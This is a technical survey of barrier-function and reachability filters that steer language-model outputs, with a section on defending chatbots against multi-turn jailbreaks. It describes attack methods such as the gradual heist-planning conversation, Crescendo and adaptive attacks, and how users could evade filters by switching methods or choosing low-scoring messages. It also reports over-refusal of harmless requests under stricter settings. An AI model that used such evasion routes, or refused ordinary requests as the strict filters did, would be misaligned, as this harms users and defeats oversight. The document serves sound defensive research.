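G is the language model, and P contains its probabilities for the next token. The action is choosing that token, as setting the acceleration is for a car. A text filter can construct the exact next state for any token by appending it to the text so far, whereas a car's filter has to allow for wet roads and worn brakes. The hard parts are scoring the resulting text and predicting what the model will write after it.

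*Taming AI Bots* (2023) described a chatbot as a system that an adversary tries to drive into a toxic state. It proposed a control that counteracts the adversary and changes the meaning as little as possible when the text is harmless. It described finding such a control as unlikely to be tractable for the chatbots of the time without further assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

A filter can act at three places in this loop.

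| Place | What the filter changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Which tokens the model may pick | The probabilities |
| A prefix | An extra token in front of the prompt, which influences all the others | The model's internal calculations |
| The hidden state | The vector from which the model computes the next token | The model's internal calculations |

A filter that checks each token first can end the text before an offensive word appears, a fallback that a moving car lacks. If the text starts out acceptable, the filter can therefore always avoid failure, as judged by the classifier. Miyaoka and Inoue reject ending the text as too strong an intervention because it makes the model's abilities useless. Stopping can also do harm, for example when advice about a medicine ends before stating the maximum dose.

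Looking ahead therefore has a different purpose in text generation than in driving. A filter that detects an insult one token before it appears can only stop the output or force in another word, but detecting it ten tokens earlier still lets the filter redirect the sentence.

### Removing tokens from the choice

CBF-LLM places its filter between the probabilities and the draw. For each candidate token, the filter appends the token to the text and has a classifier compute the score h of the result. The token stays in the draw if

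h(x′) ≥ (1 − α) h(x),

which is the barrier condition for a controller that acts in steps. The filter sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. (The paper's formula for the filter has the inequality the wrong way round, but its algorithm has it right.)

Suppose the text so far scores 0.6 and there are four candidates for the next token. The filter then requires a score of at least 0 with α = 1, 0.12 with α = 0.8, and 0.42 with α = 0.3. The last three columns show the probabilities after filtering.

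| Token | Model's probability | Score with the token added | α = 1 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −0.10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.10 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 15% | 0.30 | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| D | 5% | 0.65 | 10% | 25% | 100% |

With α = 1, the filter is a blacklist that removes only tokens that would immediately make the text unacceptable. With a smaller α, it also removes tokens that bring the text close to the limit too quickly. The drawback is that the model may have to use a token to which it assigned a very low probability.

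Miyaoka and Inoue tried the filter on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They aimed for positive text and scored it by the classifier's probability for "positive" minus the larger of its probabilities for "neutral" and "negative". They report that the barrier condition achieved the goal with fewer interventions. Positivity is a value rather than a need in Bajcsy and Fisac's sense, so this experiment tests the mechanism more than safety.

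The filter doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it can work with any model whose token probabilities are available. But it must run the classifier at least once for each candidate it considers, at every step. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025) also compares a model avoiding harmful text to a vehicle avoiding an obstacle.

CBF-LLM evaluates only one token ahead, which can be a problem, as one of Miyaoka and Inoue's examples shows. A sentence begins by denying that the reader will be a good researcher and ends by explaining that the reader already is one. The complete sentence is a compliment, but a classifier given only the first half may score it as negative. The filter would then block the sentence before the model could finish it.

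The filter can also make the opposite error and reject every likely continuation because each one lowers the score too much. It then has to search further down the list for an unlikely token that passes, and there may be none. This can happen because an ordinary classifier doesn't guarantee that every safe state has an acceptable action, as a control barrier function must.

The effect of α reverses if the text starts out unacceptable, for instance because the user's prompt is hostile. From a score of −0.5, the condition requires the next score to be at least −0.35 with α = 0.3, but at least 0 with α = 1. The blacklist is then the strictest filter, and the cautious setting allows the text to remain unacceptable for several more tokens.

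### Steering a token in front of the prompt

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, called a hidden state, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, a calculation called attention lets each vector take in information from others. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to determine the next token.

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, treat a language model's layers as steps in time. Each token's vector changes from layer to layer, and if each change is small enough, differential equations can describe the process. The researchers propose adding one token in front of every prompt and letting a controller steer its vector. The model updates the other vectors as usual, so the steered vector influences them through attention.

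The barrier function is a toxicity threshold minus a classifier's toxicity score for the text with the predicted next word added. The controller can influence this score only indirectly, because steering the first vector changes the last vector's speed before it changes its position, much as a car's accelerator changes its speed before it changes the distance to the car ahead. Silvestre and colleagues therefore use a second-order barrier function, which limits both the score and how fast it approaches the threshold.

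Their main result is that a toxicity classifier defines such a barrier function for almost every choice of the model's attention weights. In other words, at every state in the region considered, the controller can steer the prefix so that the barrier condition holds. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The vectors move continuously through the layers.
- The controller can steer the prefix at every moment and with unlimited force.
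- The classifier's score is smooth, and except well inside the safe set, there is always some direction in which it changes.
- The text starts below the threshold and is not approaching it too fast.

"Almost every" means that the exceptional weights have zero volume among all possible weights, just as a single point on a line has zero length. The proof depends on whether moving the first vector can push the last one in any direction. It can unless a certain determinant is zero. The determinant is an analytic function of the weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. One example with a non-zero determinant is therefore enough to prove that it is non-zero for almost every choice of weights. The researchers give an example in which every token attends equally to all the others.

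*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding that makes it plausible for a single token to have so much influence. In models where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the first token's movement determines the whole system's long-run behavior. In the simplest case, all the token vectors converge to the first one's starting position.

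The theorem assumes little about the classifier, which makes it general but limits its value for safety. A classifier that rated insults as polite could satisfy the theorem's assumptions as well as an accurate one. The theorem shows that a controller could keep the score below the threshold, but not that the score measures toxicity.

The theorem also covers only one word at a time, because it applies to a single pass through the layers and the model makes a new pass for each word. Each new pass must start in the safe set, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Silvestre and colleagues did not design a controller or run any experiments.

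### Keeping a strict distance from the threshold

A barrier function keeps the toxicity score from crossing the threshold but lets it come arbitrarily close, so a small error in the classifier or the model of the motion could be enough to cross it. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum distance ε to the steered prefix. Their filter uses a barrier-Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the distance h from the threshold shrinks towards ε. One of their two versions is

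V(h) = log( h / (h − ε) ).

V grows without bound as the distance shrinks towards ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at a distance of 0.3, 2.4 at 0.11 and 4.6 at 0.101. Whenever the distance falls below a chosen target, the filter lowers V towards its value at that target. This keeps V finite, so the distance can never reach ε.

This stricter guarantee needs stricter starting conditions. The distance must already exceed ε. It must also be growing fast enough if it is below the target, or not shrinking too fast if it is above. A filter can check these conditions before generation starts, but the guarantee doesn't cover prompts that fail. Hostile prompts, which most need filtering, seem the most likely to fail.

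Singh and colleagues also clarify that the earlier "almost every" result holds separately for each state, and that the exceptional weights may differ from state to state. Suppose the weights were a single number, the state was another, and control failed whenever the two were equal. A randomly chosen weight would almost certainly work at any given state, yet every weight would fail at one state. For a particular trained model, someone therefore has to check the determinant throughout the region where the filter will operate.

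The classifier must also be twice differentiable. Many practical classifiers are not, so the filter would have to use a smooth substitute. If the substitute's score is always within 0.03 of the original's, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute guarantees a margin of at least 0.07 on the original. The region must exclude states where the classifier's slope is zero, because the force needed to steer grows without limit near them.

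The researchers tested the filter on a toy transformer with two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. They set ε to 0.1 and the target distance to 0.3, and ran 150 trials.

| Measure | Barrier filter | Barrier-Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Trials that crossed the threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that came closer than ε | – | 1.3% |
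| Average steering effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Trials that crossed under a disturbance of 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Trials that crossed under a disturbance of 0.2 | 78% | 65% |

Two of the 150 trials broke the margin, which the proof rules out. The proof assumes continuous steering, but the simulation updated it at intervals, which Singh and colleagues consider a plausible cause. The effort was 56 times greater than with the ordinary barrier filter. Each result under disturbance comes from only 40 trials. The filter keeps a reserve for errors but, like the ordinary filter, forecasts nothing beyond the current pass. The researchers make no claim about deployed language models.

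### Forecasting offensive text from the hidden state

BRT-Align estimates, several words in advance, where a text is heading. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply the reachability method to a language model's hidden states. A transformer's exact state includes stored results for every earlier token, so it grows with the text. Karnik and Bansal instead use a fixed-length vector z, the latest token's hidden state at layer 20.

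Their margin ℓ is 0.5 minus the probability of offensive language, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. They recorded five open models' answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a collection designed to provoke harmful answers, and computed the margin after each token. A small network then learned a value from the recursion

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), V(z′) },

where z′ is the hidden state after the next token. A simpler version trains the network to predict the margin of the finished answer at every token. When the value falls to a chosen threshold or below, BRT-Align tries small random changes to the hidden state and picks the one with the highest value. The model then continues from the altered state.

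Unlike the recursion for the safety value function, this one has no maximum over actions. It gives the value of the model left alone, so a flag means that the text will probably become offensive if nobody intervenes. In the braking example, a car that holds its speed at 30 m/s will collide whether it starts 75 m or 750 m away, so its value when left alone is negative in both cases, even though braking could prevent the collision.

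A flagged completion is inevitable only without steering. Karnik and Bansal describe it as inevitable, but their own steering often prevents it. The filter leaves high-value texts alone, but it may intervene long before the last moment when a correction would still work, so their term "least-restrictive" may be too strong.

Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks its most probable token, so the forecast V covers only the worst moment in a single continuation. A chatbot that picks tokens at random may write something worse.

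The version trained with the recursion, used as a monitor for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, flagged 98% of offensive completions and 25% of inoffensive ones. About 14% of Llama 2's answers to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. If the same error rates apply to those answers, six flags in ten would be false alarms. These false alarms would be a nuisance if each flag stopped the text, but they matter less if a flag only triggers a small correction.

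Karnik and Bansal write that this version warns of harmful text 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. In the detailed results, the average position of the first flagged token was between the 7th and the 12th, depending on the model. Readers can't check the lead time from these results because they don't include the distance from that token to the offensive words. The simpler version raised its first flag later with all five models.

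To test the steering, the researchers used prompts that led the models to write offensive text without it. They compared BRT-Align with two methods that also adjust hidden states. SaP moves them into a learned safe region, and RE-Control moves them towards higher expected reward. Coherence is the similarity between the vectors for the prompt and the answer.

| Model | Safe with SaP | Safe with RE-Control | Safe with BRT-Align | Coherence, SaP | Coherence, BRT-Align |
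|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama2-7B | 19% | 48% | 73% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

BRT-Align was also faster. With Qwen2-1.5B, an answer took 0.8 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for SaP and 3.0 for RE-Control.

The same classifier labeled the training data and judged the test answers, so the 85% measures how often it rated steered answers as safe. A correction that exploits a blind spot in the classifier scores as well as one that makes the text harmless, and only a different classifier or human readers could distinguish the two. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that the classifier covers only offensive language, not other harms such as misinformation.

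Steering improves some of the sample answers and damages others. In one example, a patient asks for advice on self-injury. The unsteered model gives it, while the steered model responds with a question about why the patient wants to do this. In another, instead of answering a disturbing question, the steered model outputs a question about how the reader would feel as a snowstorm. Some loss of coherence is probably desirable, since an answer that drops an offensive subject resembles the prompt less, but the snowstorm answer suggests that some of the loss comes from nonsense.

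### Moving the hidden state back into a safe region

SaP, which Chen, As and Krause introduced in 2025, represents safety as a polytope, a region with flat faces. Each face corresponds to a linear constraint on the model's hidden state, and a state is safe if it satisfies all of them. When a state lies outside the polytope, SaP searches for a nearby point inside and continues from there. For instance, if both coordinates of a two-dimensional state had to be at most 1, SaP would move (1.5, 0.5) to about (1, 0.5).

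Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, criticise SaP's flat faces and its slow search, which runs again for each token that needs correcting. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains small neural networks as barrier functions, so the region can have curved boundaries. It then computes each correction directly from a formula. If z_t is the hidden state at the new token and z_{t−1} the one before it, BarrierSteer chooses the step u that minimises

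|u − (z_t − z_{t−1})|², subject to ∇h(z_t) · u + αh(z_t) ≥ 0,

where ∇h is the slope of the barrier function h. The steered state is z_{t−1} + u.

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates and h equals the first one, so a state is safe if its first coordinate is at least zero. The previous state was (1, 0), the model has moved to (−0.5, 1), and α is 1.

1. The model's own step is (−1.5, 1), and h at the new state is −0.5.
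2. The slope of h is (1, 0), so the condition becomes u₁ − 0.5 ≥ 0, where u₁ is the first coordinate of the step.
3. The permitted step closest to the model's own is (0.5, 1).
4. Adding this step to the previous state gives the steered state, (1.5, 1).

Moving the new state to the nearest safe point would have given (0, 1). BarrierSteer moves it further into the safe region than the previous state was, because the formula uses the barrier's value at the new state but adds the step to the previous state. With α = 0.01, the setting in the main tests, the result would be (1.005, 1). A larger α therefore makes the correction stronger here, whereas a larger rate constant made the filter intervene later for the robot approaching a wall.

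One correction may not be enough. If the previous state had been (−0.2, 0), the steered state with α = 0.01 would be (−0.195, 1), which is still unsafe.

The formula uses only the present and previous states, so it computes no forecast. But the training labels add some foresight, because Tran and colleagues label each whole answer as safe or unsafe and give every token in it that label. If an answer later turns harmful, the hidden state at its third word is labelled unsafe, even if the first three words are innocent. The barrier therefore learns to recognise answers that tend to end badly, much as the simpler version of BRT-Align does. In this comparison, SaP's constraints learn from the same kind of labels.

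Tran and colleagues tested the method against attacks on four models. They trained it on 320 harmful requests and tested it on 80 others. Nine standard attacks disguised or altered these requests, and the training data included examples of all nine. A tenth attack, absent from the training data, adapts its prompts to the defended model. The researchers also measured how often each model refused harmless requests and how well it solved school mathematics problems.

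| Model | Standard attacks that succeed: none / SaP / BarrierSteer | Adaptive attacks that succeed: none / SaP / BarrierSteer | Harmless requests refused: none / BarrierSteer | Mathematics score: none / BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% / 8.0% / 0.0% | 70% / 67% / 53% | 28% / 32% | 74.2 / 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% / 23.9% / 0.8% | 74% / 70% / 20% | 20% / 21% | 64.2 / 62.6 |
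| Llama2-7B | 6.1% / 6.9% / 1.3% | 72% / 76% / 2% | 42% / 43% | 20.9 / 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% / 5.4% / 0.7% | 62% / 63% / 25% | 28% / 29% | 24.9 / 13.0 |

BarrierSteer stopped almost all of the standard attacks, but it was trained on attacks of the same types, so the adaptive attack is a better test of how it handles a determined opponent. BarrierSteer reduced the success of adaptive attacks on all four models, while SaP made little difference. But more than half of the adaptive attacks on Gemma still succeeded, and this rate varied widely between training runs. On Llama 2, adding a safety reminder to the prompt stopped adaptive attacks about as well as BarrierSteer did, but made the model refuse 68% of harmless requests.

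Tran and colleagues write that BarrierSteer maintained the models' mathematical performance, but Qwen's math score fell by about half. The score was still only 13.0 with a tenth of the usual steering strength. SaP and two methods that steer in a fixed direction caused a similar loss.

SaP performed much better in this study than in Karnik and Bansal's. With Qwen2-1.5B, it prevented over three-quarters of the standard attacks that had succeeded without it, whereas Karnik and Bansal found it made only 12% of offensive answers safe. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Tran and colleagues also trained SaP on the same data as their own method, while Karnik and Bansal reused the original code and settings. BRT-Align's large lead over SaP may therefore depend heavily on how SaP was set up. Neither study compared BRT-Align with BarrierSteer.

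The formula makes BarrierSteer fast. With Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds to correct a token, compared with 191 for SaP and 140 for a shortened version of SaP's search. These figures exclude token generation time.

BarrierSteer merges separately trained barriers into one function that approximates the smallest of their values without exceeding it, so if the merged value is at least zero, every barrier is satisfied. Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. Without steering, 22.8% of Qwen's answers in their test were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. With flat boundaries instead of curved ones, the rate with all 14 barriers was 2.9%.

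Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the merged barrier condition, given a local approximation of how the hidden state changes. The proof covers only the learned barrier and the hidden state, so it still holds when the barrier rates a harmful text's hidden states as safe. Adaptive attacks may succeed by finding such texts.

Stronger steering stopped more of these attacks on Qwen2-1.5B, but at a high cost. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

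| α | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50.2 |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 37.8 |

Going from 0.001 to 0.01 more than halved the successful attacks with almost no loss. At 0.1, the model already refused most harmless requests.

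## Filtering a conversation over many turns

BarrierSteer and the other text filters work within a single answer, but a person who wants a harmful answer can spread the request over several messages, none of which looks alarming alone. Researchers call this a multi-turn jailbreak. A jailbreak is any attempt to get a model to break its safety rules.

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot about heist films. The user starts with the films' appeal, gradually moves to how the characters plan their crimes, and in the sixth question asks the chatbot to outline a heist. A language model scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). The first five answers scored 3 or less, and the sixth scored 5.

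### Why the state has to be the whole dialogue

Whether the message "Now combine those steps into a plan" is harmful depends on whether the conversation before it was about moving house or robbing a bank. A filter's state therefore needs to include more than the latest message.

Averaging the risk scores of individual messages doesn't solve the problem either. If nine messages score 0.05 and the tenth scores 0.95, the average is only 0.14. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that found such averages insufficient by construction. It also cites human testers whose multi-turn attacks succeeded over 70% of the time against defences that single-message attacks beat less than 10% of the time. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) likewise concludes, partly from 537 attack conversations written by people, that a detector has to consider the dialogue's history.

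A guarantee for each turn also gives little assurance over a long conversation. If a model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe in every turn, multiplying these chances guarantees only a 90% chance that it stays safe for two turns, 86% for three and 60% for ten. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) finds that this method allows at most two turns if the whole conversation must have a 90% chance of being safe. Control engineers avoid this decay by keeping the system in a set of states that it never has to leave, as the braking filter does for the car. Hu and colleagues tried to do the same for a dialogue.

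### How NBF-LLM follows a dialogue

The NBF-LLM filter is named after the neural barrier function, a barrier function that a neural network learns from data. Each step in the filter's dynamical system is one turn of the conversation, not one token.

1. An existing embedding network turns each user message and each answer into a vector of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
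2. A small network f computes the state after turn k as x_k = f(x_{k−1}, u_k), where u_k is the vector for the user's message and the first state is zero. A second network predicts the vector for the chatbot's answer from x_k and u_k. Training reduces the error in this prediction, which encourages the state to keep whatever part of the history affects the answers.
3. GPT-4o scores every turn of the recorded conversations from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as unsafe. A third network learns to predict this score from the previous state and the new message, before the chatbot answers. Its output h is the probability of a 5 minus the probability of the likeliest safe score.
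4. The barrier function is the highest h that any reasonable next message could produce, plus a threshold η. A state is safe if this total is negative. Positive values therefore mean danger, the reverse of the car's spare distance.
5. At run time, the filter computes h for the message the user has actually sent. If h + η is zero or more, it blocks the message before the chatbot receives it. Otherwise the chatbot answers as usual.

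Suppose the third network assigns a probability of 30% to a score of 5, and 40%, 15%, 10% and 5% to the four safe scores. Then h is −0.10 and the message passes. If the safe scores instead have probabilities of 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, h is +0.05 and the filter blocks the message, although the total probability of a safe score is still 70%.

In the heist conversation, h was about −0.56 at the first turn and +0.0002 at the sixth, so the filter blocked the sixth question. The attacking program asked for an example of a film scene instead. For that question h was −0.0009, so the filter let it through, and the judge gave the answer a 3.

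Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if, at every turn, the barrier function is negative and would still be negative after any reasonable next message. Nobody can compute this, because people can write an unlimited number of messages. The researchers therefore assume that each message in their recorded attacks was the most dangerous one available at that point. They also assume that these conversations were under control until the last three turns, and train the barrier function to be negative for the earlier turns. This extra training reduced the success rate of one type of attack on GPT-3.5-turbo from 38.5% to 13.5%.

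As with BarrierSteer, the proof covers only the learned score, not whether that score is right.

### Attack rates and the cost of a stricter threshold

The training data came from 5,327 conversations in which programs using four attack methods tried to get harmful answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. The tests used three of these methods (ActorAttack, Crescendo and Opposite-day) with 200 other harmful goals. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, and its last column covers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

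| Defence | ActorAttack succeeds | Crescendo succeeds | Opposite-day succeeds | MMLU score | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 45.0% | 40.5% | 66.0 | 7.8% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 28.0% | 33.5% | 29.5% | 65.7 | 17.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 7.0% | 26.5% | 44.0% | 63.3 | 21.7% |
| NBF-LLM, η = 0 | 12.0% | 36.0% | 31.0% | 64.5 | 8.7% |
| NBF-LLM, η = 0.001 | 4.0% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 46.7 | 9.6% |

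With η = 0, the filter stopped about as many attacks overall as fine-tuning did and refused far fewer harmless questions, which supports the researchers' claim of a better trade-off. However, its strongest results against attacks came from the stricter setting, η = 0.001, which cut ActorAttack's success rate against GPT-4o from 60.0% to 3.5% and Crescendo's from 56.5% to 26.0%. With η = 0, Crescendo still succeeded against GPT-4o in 48.5% of cases.

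The stricter setting blocked 28% of the general-knowledge questions in MMLU that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Blocked questions counted as wrong answers, so GPT-4o's score fell from 87.0 to 62.7. Hu and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar questions that arrive without context. The loss was smaller on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, where a fixed apology replaced each blocked answer and the score fell from 9.35 to 8.77 out of 10.

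A change of 0.001 can matter this much because many messages score very close to zero. In the heist conversation, the stricter filter would also have blocked the question about a film scene.

The filter works with models it was not trained on, since it needs no access to their internal calculations. With η = 0.001, it reduced ActorAttack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 20.0% to 4.0%. When the researchers left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of the training data, these attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B in 17.5% and 15.0% of cases, well below the rates without a defence. The filter is small, with 115 million parameters including the embedding network.

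### An independent test

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran the released filter with η = 0 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted how many of 120 harmful goals each of seven attack methods achieved. They also proposed a rival defence, TRACE, which fine-tunes the chatbot to assess the conversation before every answer. The chatbot lists signs of manipulation, weighs an innocent reading of the user's intentions against a hostile one, and then answers fully, answers in general terms or declines.

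| Defence | Attack success, average | Attack success, lowest to highest | Harmless requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 45.0–98.3% | 93.0% |
| LLaMA-Guard-3, given the conversation | 55.1% | 20.8–94.2% | 90.3% |
| NBF-LLM | 50.6% | 7.5–87.4% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard, fine-tuned on attack conversations | 44.4% | 19.2–79.2% | 87.5% |
| Safety reminder about the whole conversation | 44.0% | 11.7–71.7% | 61.1% |
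| Red-Queen-Guard, fine-tuned on attack conversations | 37.5% | 9.2–80.0% | 78.8% |
| STAIR, which reasons before answering | 31.4% | 10.0–69.2% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 1.7–21.7% | 93.3% |

NBF-LLM reduced the success of the attacks tested in both studies by similar proportions, although its average looks much worse here than in the original study. With the same η, Crescendo's success rate fell from 74.2% to 60.0% here and from 45.0% to 36.0% in the original study, a reduction of about a fifth in both. ActorAttack's success rate fell by 83% here and 72% there. The starting rates differ partly because Miah and colleagues used a newer version of Llama, other attacking models and different limits on the number of attempts.

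The other five attacks were absent from NBF-LLM's training data, and its results on them varied widely. It cut one attack's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5% and another's from 48.3% to 31.7%, but it reduced the other three rates by only about a tenth or less. So the filter generalises to some new attacks, as Hu and colleagues claimed, but a builder can't tell in advance which ones it will stop.

The comparison favours TRACE because its training data included five of the seven attacks. TRACE still did better on the two attacks that neither defence had trained on, which succeeded on average about 20% of the time against TRACE and 53% against NBF-LLM. However, this evidence comes from TRACE's own developers. TRACE also writes an average of 251 tokens of reasoning per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack, whereas NBF-LLM adds only a few small networks. Miah and colleagues did not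 report results for the stricter η, which would probably have stopped more attacks but also blocked more harmless requests.

### What carries over from control theory

Summarizing the history in a state and aiming to keep that state inside a safe set both transfer well to conversations, but the guarantee is harder to transfer. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes the usual setting, where the equations of motion are given and the controller chooses an input that satisfies the barrier condition. In NBF-LLM, the input is the user's message, which the filter can block but not choose.

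The filter also does not change the chatbot's answers. In the microwave dialogue, the child's question is harmless and the danger lies in the advice, so NBF-LLM could protect the child only by blocking the question. Bajcsy and Fisac propose searching for a better reply instead. This is harder, because the set of possible replies is as open as the set of possible messages. TRACE can answer in general terms, which is a small step in that direction. *One Turn Too Late* also considers the reply by looking for the earliest turn at which delivering it would make the whole conversation sufficient for harmful action.

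Another weakness is that NBF-LLM's learned dynamics update the state from the user's messages alone and never correct it with the chatbot's actual answers. This is like estimating a car's distance from a queue from its pedal commands, without ever measuring the gap. The estimate depends on how GPT-3.5-turbo behaved under four kinds of attack, so it may be wrong for a newer model that would have refused at the second turn. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that performance may degrade on models that differ greatly from those they studied.

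Bajcsy and Fisac's adversary is virtual, but a chatbot can also face real adversaries, who will look for whatever the designers left out. Because these users can choose how to attack, the highest success rate matters more than the average. Among the seven attack methods that Miah and colleagues tested, the most successful against NBF-LLM achieved 87.4% of the goals, while the most successful against TRACE achieved 21.7%. Miah and colleagues also measured the effort each success required. NBF-LLM multiplied that effort by 31 for one attack but by only 1.1 for another, so a user could avoid most of the added effort by switching methods.

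Hu and colleagues tested an attack that uses the filter's own scores. At each turn, the attacking program wrote three candidate messages and sent the one with the highest h. Crescendo's success rate against the filtered GPT-3.5-turbo rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a high h makes a message more likely to be blocked, and someone trying to evade the filter would choose a low one. The researchers expect that stronger attacks could get around the filter. TRACE has a similar weakness, since a user who knows its list of warning signs could try to avoid them.

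A hostile user can also learn from refusals. In the heist example, NBF-LLM scored the blocked question and its replacement from the same state, so the failed attempt did not make the filter more cautious. TRACE counts persistence after a refusal as a sign of manipulation, but only within one conversation. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that treats separate attempts as parts of one episode and updates as the episode continues. To do this across conversations, a filter would have to keep records of what people ask and recognise people when they return.

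## Testing a filter and reading its guarantee

A claim that a filter is safe can rest on a proof, trials, or both. According to Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, a correctly built filter keeps the system out of the inferred failure set forever, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof is short, and most of the difficulty is in its conditions.

### The theorem and its proof

Let z be the AI system's latent state, a a proposed action, F the inferred failure set and π the fallback policy. The fallback-safe set Ω contains every latent state from which π keeps the system out of F for all future time, whatever people do within the predictive action bound. The monitor gives each action a score Δ(z, a), and it is accurate if

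Δ(z, a) ≥ 0 implies that z is outside F and that every state that can follow a lies in Ω.

The filter permits the action if Δ(z, a) ≥ 0 and otherwise applies π(z). The theorem is then

if Δ(z₀, π(z₀)) ≥ 0, then z_t is outside F for all t ≥ 0.

The proof shows by induction that every z_t lies in Ω.

1. The fallback's own action passes at the start, so z₀ is outside F and the fallback would lead from there into Ω. The fallback therefore avoids failure from z₀ onwards, which means that z₀ is in Ω.
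2. Suppose z_t is in Ω. If the proposed action passes, the next state is in Ω because the monitor is accurate. If it doesn't pass, the fallback acts. The next state is again in Ω, because a fallback that works from z_t must still work one step later.
3. Every z_t is therefore in Ω, and no state in Ω is in F.

The proof doesn't depend on how the task policy chooses its actions, so the result holds even if the model is careless or malicious. The monitor also only has to be right when it approves an action. If it rejects a harmless one, the fallback takes over and the system stays safe. Hsu and colleagues, who proved a similar theorem for robots, include this requirement in their definition of a monitor. Their definition of a filter doesn't specify what happens if the monitor mistakenly rejects the fallback itself, but the switch in this proof applies the fallback anyway. A filter that searches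 for a slightly altered action also needs to apply the fallback when it finds none.

### How the conditions break

| Condition | How a learned system can break it | Where the break shows |
|---|---|---|
| The start is safe | The user's first message already puts the conversation outside Ω | The monitor rejects the fallback's own action at the first step |
| The monitor is accurate when it approves | The value network overestimates what the fallback can do | The fallback fails when testers run it from approved states |
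| The world model covers everything that can happen next | The training data lack an object, a tool or a topic | Predicted and observed latent states drift apart |
| People stay within the bound | The simulated users behind the bound were more patient than real ones | Recorded replies fall outside the predicted set |
| The failure set matches real harm | The labels omit a harm, or the latent state has no trace of it | Complaints, injuries and the verdicts of independent judges |
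| The filter checks every action in time | The computation is too slow, or an agent has an unfiltered route to its tools | The log of executed actions contains some that the monitor never scored |

ReGuard does not meet the condition on the monitor, because its monitor rejected only 56% of unrecoverable actions. Even an exact solution of Bajcsy and Fisac's equation can fail to meet it, because the equation averages over possible observations, while the proof holds only if every possible observation leads into Ω.

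Testers can detect most of these breaks by comparing the filter's predictions with recordings. This comparison won't reveal harms missing from the failure set or unfamiliar situations that the encoder maps to familiar latent states.

The theorem covers only the moments when the filter decides. Hsu and colleagues warn that designers who work in discrete steps must also ensure that nothing fails between steps. That gap may be a tenth of a second for a car, but for a chatbot it can include everything a person does before writing again.

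### Three hundred clean trials

Nobody can yet prove that a large network meets these conditions everywhere. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore propose using statistical methods, such as scenario optimisation, conformal prediction and PAC-Bayes theory, to bound how often a learned filter fails.

In the simplest case, testers run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were ε, the chance of this result would be (1 − ε)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% at ε = 0.99%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no trial fails, the 95% bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

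| Trials | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.57% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% |

A 1% bound is weak for a popular service. With a million conversations a day, it allows nearly 10,000 failures a day.

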